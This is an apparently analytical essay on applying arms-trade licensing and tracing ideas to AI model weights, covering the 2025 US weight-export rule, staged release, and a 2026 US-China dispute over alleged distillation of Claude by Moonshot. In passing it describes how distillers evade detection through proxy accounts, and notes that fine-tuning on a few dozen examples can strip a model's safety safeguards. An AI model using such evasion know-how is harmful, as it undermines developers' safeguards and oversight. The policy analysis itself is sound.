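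Officials then assess the risk, often with advice from the foreign, defence and interior ministries. They ask whether F needs the rifles and can store them safely, whether its police have misused weapons before, and whether the brokers and shippers are reliable. If F has only 1,000 armed officers, an order for 3,000 rifles is suspicious. E could approve a smaller number, help F improve its armouries first, or refuse. Only 66 states, 36 of them in Europe, reported doing such assessments for small-arms exports, although some of the states that didn't don't export arms at all.

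If E approves, customs officers can compare the serial numbers in the crates with those on the paperwork. F should confirm the rifles' arrival with a delivery verification certificate, but exporters don't always request one and importers don't always send it. E could then send inspectors to count the rifles in F's armouries. For many years the United States was almost the only country to do this. Some European governments have become interested since the mid-2010s, while others worry about the cost, the legal basis and the appearance of policing another country's territory.

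E can suspend or revoke the licence if it learns that F's application was false or that the situation in F has deteriorated. This stops only rifles that have not yet left, but even a late discovery has some value. If E ships 1,000 a year and discovers in the second year that F's police are selling them, it can withhold the last 1,000 and refuse the next order.

### Members and reports

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) had 118 parties at the start of its annual conference in August 2026, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Membership is lowest in Asia, where 23% of states have joined.

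The three largest military powers have taken different positions on the treaty. The United States, which has the most experience of inspecting its exports abroad, signed it in 2013 but notified the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the treaty, then joined in 2020 and attended the August conference as a party. Russia also abstained and has never signed. Neither Russia nor the United States is on the conference's attendance list.

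Reporting is incomplete. In figures presented to the conference, *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) counts 70 annual reports for 2025 out of 115 due, or 61%. The rate for 2015 is 87%, but states have had a decade to send in late reports for that year. Measured at the first conference after each year, the rate began at 72% and has since stayed between 54% and 64%.

States kept 8% of their 2015 reports and 30% of their 2025 reports from the public. About 49 reports were public for each of those two years, even though the number due had nearly doubled.

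Many public reports also contain little detail. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) finds that only 23% of parties submitted a report for 2024 detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent. That is the lowest share so far, according to ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026), from the same organisation. However, more states than the year before broke their transfers down by type of weapon and distinguished approved exports from actual ones.

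### What the August 2026 conference did

The conference met in Geneva from August 24 to 28, with 110 states attending. Most of its decisions concerned guidance and further talks. It called on all parties to regulate arms brokers, endorsed a flowchart for assessing the risk of gender-based violence, and encouraged regional meetings at which officials can share details of real diversion cases. It also continued work on a five-year strategy, which the 2025 conference started and governments hope to adopt in August 2027. It warned that unpaid contributions were putting future meetings at risk.

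Governments made less progress on harder questions. Article 4 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to control exports of weapon parts, but Control Arms counts only 53 that do. Governments asked a working group to keep discussing national control lists but did not agree to set up a technical group on them.

Before the conference, Control Arms and Maat for Peace, another campaign group, had asked governments to discuss arms exports linked to the war in Sudan. Delegations expressed concern about the exports but did not commit to any follow-up. Control Arms used the case to argue against export licences with no end date, which it considers inconsistent with Article 7(7). Its legal argument is open to challenge, because that paragraph only "encourages" a state to reassess a licence when it gets new information. The practical objection is stronger, because nobody is required to review a licence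 that never expires.

### Does the treaty change exports?

No published study seems to have isolated the treaty's effect on arms exports, and doing so would be difficult. Simply comparing members with non-members would mislead, because governments that already restrained their exports were probably more willing to join. Annual reports are also a poor source, because they leave out refused licences and end users.

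Critics of the Arms Trade Treaty still have a plausible case. Two of the largest exporters are outside it, parties can interpret "overriding risk" as they like, and nobody punishes a bad decision. Alwishewa makes a more basic criticism in *Supranational small arms control and the challenges of dichotomization*. International agreements mostly treat legal exports and illicit trafficking as separate problems with separate rules, although legal exports supply much of the illicit market. States defend their right to import arms for self-defence, so they accept few limits on legal transfers. Alwishewa also objects that arms sales and military aid carry different obligations. Article 11 of the treaty partly answers the criticism about legal and illicit trade by making diversion a concern, though a weak one, of the office that licenses legal exports.

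The European Union defends the treaty as central to regulating the arms trade. The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026) reports the EU's statement that its members issued more than 31,000 export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, and assessed them under binding common criteria. This is weak evidence for the treaty, because the EU adopted those criteria in 2008, five years before the treaty, and the number of licences granted doesn't show how many dangerous sales its members refused.

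A better reply is that the treaty gives courts and officials rules to apply. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 fighter aircraft parts to Israel, relying on both the treaty and EU rules. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision on exports belonged to the government, but ordered it to reassess the licence, which dated from 2016 and had no end date. The outcome might have been the same under EU rules alone.

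The treaty may have more effect in countries that had no such rules before. According to national reports, 17 states regulated arms brokers in 2003 and 108 did by 2024, though the Programme of Action also asked states to regulate brokers, and more states now report. Giezendanner and colleagues find that many countries now have adequate laws, but that the reports do not show how risk assessments work in practice or whether enforcement is effective. The treaty has probably helped to spread licensing systems, but it is unknown whether it has stopped many shipments.

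### The American rule on closed weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled items for the first time. The new entry was export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

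The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate of training calculations is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens). That is a little over a third of the threshold, so even one of the largest open models of 2024 would have fallen below it.

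The rule would have required developers to get a licence before sending controlled weights abroad, with an exemption for many transfers by companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries. It also covered some weights produced in other countries on advanced chips made with American technology. It set security standards for storing weights overseas, much as an arms exporter might insist on a secure armoury. Customers who used a model over the internet needed no licence for its weights, because they never received them.

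The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. The weakest controlled models would therefore have become exempt each time somebody published a stronger open model.

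Under this exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer would have needed none to publish them to everyone, including that customer. An arms exporter cannot avoid a licence by offering its rifles to the whole world. The commercial value of closed weights would have discouraged most companies from publishing to avoid a licence, but a company that already intended to publish would have lost nothing by doing so.

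On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody ever had to apply for a licence under the entry. The administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mainly about chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether licensing closed weights would have worked.

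### Why published files fall outside

The exemption for published weights followed a much older principle. American export rules generally don't apply to published information or software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing it. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, also exclude technology and software in the public domain. The principle protects scientists, who would otherwise have to check whether a journal article needed an export licence.

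The exclusion is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. It has already done so for guns. Since 2020, its rules have covered some files for making a gun or its frame or receiver even after someone has posted them online, if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly. The department could write a similar exception for model weights that met some test of danger. The rule would apply to the person who uploads the file but, like the laws on gun designs, would have trouble with copies already in circulation.

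A statute is a harder obstacle to such controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign trade in a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress barred the use of this power against "informational materials" such as books and films, an exemption often called the Berman Amendment. In 1994 it extended the exemption to any format or medium, with exceptions for some controlled exports and for espionage. The 2018 act that authorizes ordinary export licensing seems to refer to the same exemption.

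No court seems to have decided whether weights are informational materials. A developer could argue that weights are a file of numbers that people publish, read and study, and that the file contains a great deal of text in compressed form. The government could reply that people mostly run weights to do work, as they would a machine, and that weights, unlike a book, can be used to write malware. In 2020, federal judges relied on the exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, so courts have been willing to apply it to technology that Congress did not have in mind. The question would become urgent if the United States imposed the sanctions it has threatened on Chinese developers.

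The First Amendment might also protect weights. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The precedent may not extend to weights, because people write source code partly to communicate with each other, whereas nobody writes weights by hand. Even if it did, the government could still defend a narrow restriction by showing a serious enough danger.

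### Where a licence could still apply

There are four main places where a government could require permission, and they resemble an arms licence to very different degrees.

A government could require a licence to publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Officials would then do something like an assessment under Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, but with everyone in the world as the end user. Instead of judging whether a particular buyer was reliable, they would have to estimate how much harm the worst users could do with this model that they couldn't do with models already public. They could not reverse a mistaken approval once the weights were published. They could also attach conditions to the licence. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more useful than training the model to refuse requests, since the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples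 can undo such safeguards.

Hugging Face lets an uploader gate a model, so that people must log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. Automatic approval is weaker than a licence because it records people's answers without verifying them. Individual approval is closer to an end-user certificate, though usually no government backs the applicant's promise.

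A law could forbid websites from hosting certain models, or require them to check who downloads the models. Hugging Face is an American company, so American law applies to it. The same law would be much harder to enforce against ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and almost impossible to enforce against file-sharing networks. Rules for hosts would work best in the first hours after a dangerous model is uploaded, before many people have copied it.

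The arms model fits closed weights well, whether they are sold or stolen. A company that wants to install its model in a foreign customer's data centre knows who the customer is, can write conditions into the contract, and can mark each copy so that a leaked one can be traced to its first recipient. Licensing won't stop thieves, and stealing trade secrets is already a crime, but a government can make good security a condition of exporting weights and inspect for it.

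The table compares what a licensing office could do in each situation.

| | Rifles | Closed weights sold abroad | Gated download | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the recipient | Yes, from the certificate | Yes, from the contract | Only if someone checks | No |
| Forbid passing it on | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the terms | Rarely, and with little effect |
| Check after delivery | Count the rifles | Audit the data centre | Hardly possible | No |
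| Stop later deliveries | Yes | Yes, for new versions | Yes, for new versions | Yes, by publishing no more |

A post-delivery check is also less informative for weights than for rifles. If E's inspectors count 3,000 rifles in F's armouries, the police can't have sold any of them. But if they find a model's weights safely stored in a data centre, the customer may still have given someone a copy. The inspectors would have to examine access logs and security, which would show how easy copying was but not whether it happened.

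### The case against controlling public files

Opponents argue first that controls would fail. Gomes expects restrictions in one jurisdiction to do little, because weights cross borders easily. An American licensing requirement would also not cover the strongest open model, which is Chinese. If a rule stopped only American releases, dangerous users would still have the stronger model, and lawful users might switch to it too.

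MacCarthy answers that criminals also evade gun bans, but the bans still save lives. This is a fair reply to the claim that a rule must work perfectly to be worth having. The reply is weaker for files than for guns, because a single smuggled file, unlike a smuggled gun, can supply everybody.

Controls would also harm research. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings. To repeat an experiment, they need the same model, and the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. Nearly all the fingerprinting tests described earlier used public models, so a strict licensing system would have held back the methods that might help to enforce it. Companies could give researchers special access, but they would then choose who could examine their products.

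Defenders need open models as well. A hospital or a bank may not want to send confidential data or details of a security flaw to another company, but it can run an open model on its own computers. Licensing would delay law-abiding organisations like these more than it would delay a criminal who already has the weights. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends on the task. If a model helps both sides find software flaws, the defender still has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while the attacker needs only one machine without it.

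Controls on weights could also concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments hold the best models, everyone else depends on their prices and judgement. Some large developers of closed models would gain commercially from restrictions on open ones, so their safety arguments deserve careful scrutiny, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

The US telecommunications agency NTIA considered these arguments in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The finding is now dated, since today's open models are far more capable than those NTIA examined. The recommendation still seems right, but it only helps if somebody decides in advance which test results would justify acting.

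### The case for releasing in stages

Much of this case against control concerns weights that are already public. It is less persuasive for weights that haven't been released, because a developer that withholds a harmless model by mistake can publish it a month later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can never withdraw it.

In a tiered release, a developer first offers the model only as an online service, where it can watch for misuse and cut off users. It then gives the weights to vetted researchers and security teams, and publishes them if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 may not have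 been dangerous.

The middle stage is the hardest to keep secure, as Meta learned when its first LLaMA model leaked within days. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but a group large enough to represent the world's researchers would probably leak the weights eventually. A developer should therefore share weights with such a group only if it could tolerate their becoming public early. For more dangerous models, it could let researchers work with the weights on its own computers, which would protect the weights but make the researchers somewhat less independent.

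Competition also limits how long a stage can usefully last. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so if a developer holds back its weights for a year, someone else will probably publish an equally capable model first. A delay of 60 or 90 days could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to find and fix the flaws the model makes easy to exploit. A longer delay would require the other leading developers to wait too, and several of them are in China.

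## Would the United States and China take part?

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched about a week earlier. The United States and China had no agreed procedure for checking such a claim, and they would need one before they could trace models together.

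### The accusation and the reply

Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also wrote that the company had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. But Chow notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3.

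Moonshot had denied copying other models the day before. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's performance came from a new architecture, not distillation. After Kratsios's post, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen quotes the reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

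If Xian's dates are right, Fable can't have shaped most of K3's training. It could still have made a smaller contribution, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers in days. Xian's reply also doesn't cover Anthropic's older models, which Moonshot could have been querying for months.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot was distilling its Claude models. Its February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a figure of over 23 million for May to July and describes a system that Moonshot built to turn saved exchanges into training data. However, these campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic mentions Fable in only one distillation case, which concerns another Chinese company,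 Zhipu. Zhipu gave up on Fable after the model's cybersecurity safeguards got in the way.

So Kratsios may have been right that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, but wrong about which Claude model. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence about Fable. But Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much they contributed to K3. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), 23 million of them would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a training run on 20 trillion tokens, a size Huang used as an example. But a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model a lot, so the contribution could have been trivial or important.

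### Why the evidence is in the logs

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, as Feng reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). Distillation copies no weights, so comparing K3's weights with Fable's would probably have shown no match even if K3 was distilled from Fable. Similar answers from the two models would not have proved much either, because K3 could have learned from Claude's writing, which is widely available on the web.

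An accuser therefore has to rely on records of who asked Claude what, and what they did with the answers.

| What the accuser has to show | Where the evidence is | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain accounts collected large numbers of answers | Account and traffic logs | Anthropic |
| Moonshot controlled the accounts | Internet addresses, payments, request metadata | Anthropic, resellers, payment companies |
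| Moonshot trained K3 on the answers | Training data and logs | Moonshot |

In February Anthropic linked accounts to Moonshot partly because metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is reasonable evidence about who controlled the accounts, though others mostly have to trust Anthropic's description of it. Only Moonshot's records could show directly what went into K3.

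Resellers make tracing harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers generally reach it through proxy services that run thousands of accounts. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without opening an account.

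### What the United States did next

As of early December 2026, the United States does not seem to have imposed sanctions on Moonshot or put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Earlier, an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

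In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Their joint advisory calls the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models each company went after. The advisory is more specific than a post on X, but it is still one government's account.

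The measures that followed in November concerned chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the matter say that Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One of them says Zhipu's next flagship model is late partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved.

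On November 23 the department also filed a rule adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips but did not say they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Moonshot is not one of the seven. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of them is a subsidiary of Alibaba.

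The investigation behind these listings resembled a gun trace. American officials asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, then carried out an inspection with Singaporean officials and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. They could do this because a chip is a physical object with a maker and a chain of buyers. They could not trace Claude's answers this way once somebody had copied them into a training file, because there would be no physical object to inspect.

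### No request and no duty to reply

If the dispute had been about a rifle, the United States could have sent China a request under the International Tracing Instrument, and China would have been politically committed to answering it or explaining its refusal. The two countries have no agreed way to make such a request about a model. Moonshot's staff could answer Kratsios with a joke because neither the company nor its government had any duty to say more.

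They also had no shared standard of proof and didn't agree on what the offence was. Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate and objected to doing it covertly. Shen quotes AI experts who replied that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so using it isn't theft of intellectual property. Opening accounts under false names breaks Anthropic's terms of service and may be fraud, but that doesn't settle whether the resulting model is illicit.

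Under the Instrument, the state that finds a gun decides whether it is illicit, which avoids this argument. China could hardly accept the same rule for distillation, because it would let the United States decide the main point in dispute before China had answered.

A neutral examiner might be more acceptable. Anthropic could give the examiner the answers Claude sent to the suspect accounts, and the examiner could search Moonshot's training data for them. Many exact matches would be strong evidence, and neither company would have to show its data to the other. But Moonshot could withhold the incriminating files. Developers can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Anthropic reports that Zhipu cleaned the reasoning it collected from Claude, which would make exact matches less common.

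### What each government would gain and lose

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, while the leading American models are closed. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that people have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A register of public models would therefore require much more from Chinese developers than from the leading American ones. A system for judging claims of distillation would depend on American companies giving access to their logs. Each government would probably prefer the part that examines the other country's companies.

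The United States has good reasons to want a register. American companies build on Chinese models, as NVIDIA did with Qwen, and if researchers found a hidden flaw in one of those models, officials might want to know which products it affected. Police would also like to know where a modified model used in a crime came from.

The United States' strongest reason to refuse is that it can already act alone. The Commerce Department put seven companies on the Entity List because it judged the risk to be significant, and a standard of proof shared with China would be harder to meet. Chip controls also seem to be slowing Chinese developers without Beijing's help. A duty to answer tracing requests would apply to American companies too, so Chinese police could ask Hugging Face who had uploaded a model, and that person might be a dissident. Some Americans want to ban Chinese open models, and they might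 oppose a system that made those models easier to trust.

China would gain some protection from accusations like the one against Moonshot, because Washington would have to present evidence, and the company could respond to it. Chinese developers also have disputes with each other, such as the one over Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen. A record of K3's origins that outsiders could check might also reassure foreign customers worried about using it.

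Protecting its own secrets gives Beijing another reason to take part. Anthropic reports that over one ten-day period Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. The data that reached Anthropic through Moonshot included footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities and live login details from major Chinese companies. If this is accurate, the Chinese government should want to know which model is really answering. Lineage records would not show this, because they describe a model's ancestors, not where a company sends its customers' requests. The government would need records from the company running the service.

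However, complete records would also give Washington evidence to use against Chinese companies. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3, according to Feng, and an honest training record could confirm or refute the allegation about Thailand. Cisco's definition of derivation includes distillation, so a developer that had trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude as a parent. A company that expected sanctions would be very tempted to leave Claude out.

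For these reasons, a first agreement would probably have to cover only models made from other models' weights and leave distillation for later. Such an agreement would not have helped with K3, but it would cover most of what fingerprints can check.

### Diplomacy so far

In 2026 American officials raised distillation as a grievance in their dealings with China and other countries. In April the White House issued a memo accusing foreign actors of large-scale distillation campaigns, a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told American diplomats in a cable to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar reports. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously. The cable could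 win support from third countries, but it gave Washington no channel for requesting records from Beijing.

The two governments have reached a narrow agreement on AI before. They held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment included no way to verify it and required little of either side. A common format for naming the models from which a public model was derived might require almost as little, but exchanging account records would be much more sensitive.

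### The terms that brought both countries in

The United States and China both accepted the International Tracing Instrument on terms that suited them. The United States got a political agreement instead of a treaty, and China could keep marking its weapons with geometric symbols. To get such broad participation, negotiators settled for a text with no fixed deadlines, decisions by consensus, and reports that no inspector checks. Of the two countries, only China has joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which is binding.

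An agreement on models would therefore probably have to be voluntary for both countries to accept it. It would let each country keep its own marking methods and refuse tracing requests on grounds of national security. Developers could also give a neutral body the means to read their watermarks, much as most countries that mark guns with symbols give Interpol the key to those symbols.

The alternative is a stricter agreement among fewer countries. The United States and its allies could, for example, buy AI products only from companies that document their models' lineage, and Chinese developers who wanted to sell to them would have to comply. This would not require China's consent, but it would give the operators of Chinese websites no reason to answer requests about the people who upload models.

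### Testing without permission

Weak official checking matters less for public models than for guns. Foreign researchers can't count the rifles in an army's stores, so they can do little to check a government's report. But a laboratory in California can fingerprint K3, and one in Shanghai can fingerprint OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without permission from the developer or either government. A developer that lied about a model's parent would run a real risk of being caught, at least if the parent was also public.

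Closed models are more difficult to check. If Anthropic suspected that a Chinese company had stolen Fable's weights, rather than its answers, Anthropic could compare the weights with the company's published model. Everyone else would have to trust Anthropic's result or find an examiner both sides accepted. Xu and Sheng have proposed a cryptographic proof of a secret model's fingerprint, which might eventually make such a comparison easier to believe.

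Tests also can't identify people. If American police matched a malicious version of Kimi to a file on Alibaba's site ModelScope, they would need Alibaba to tell them which account uploaded it. Chinese police would need the same help from Hugging Face for a file uploaded there.

The two governments could probably copy requests of this kind more easily than any other part of gun tracing. Each request would concern one file, one account and a crime that both countries recognise, so neither government would have to accept the other's view of distillation. Either government could still refuse a request that looked political, as it can with guns.
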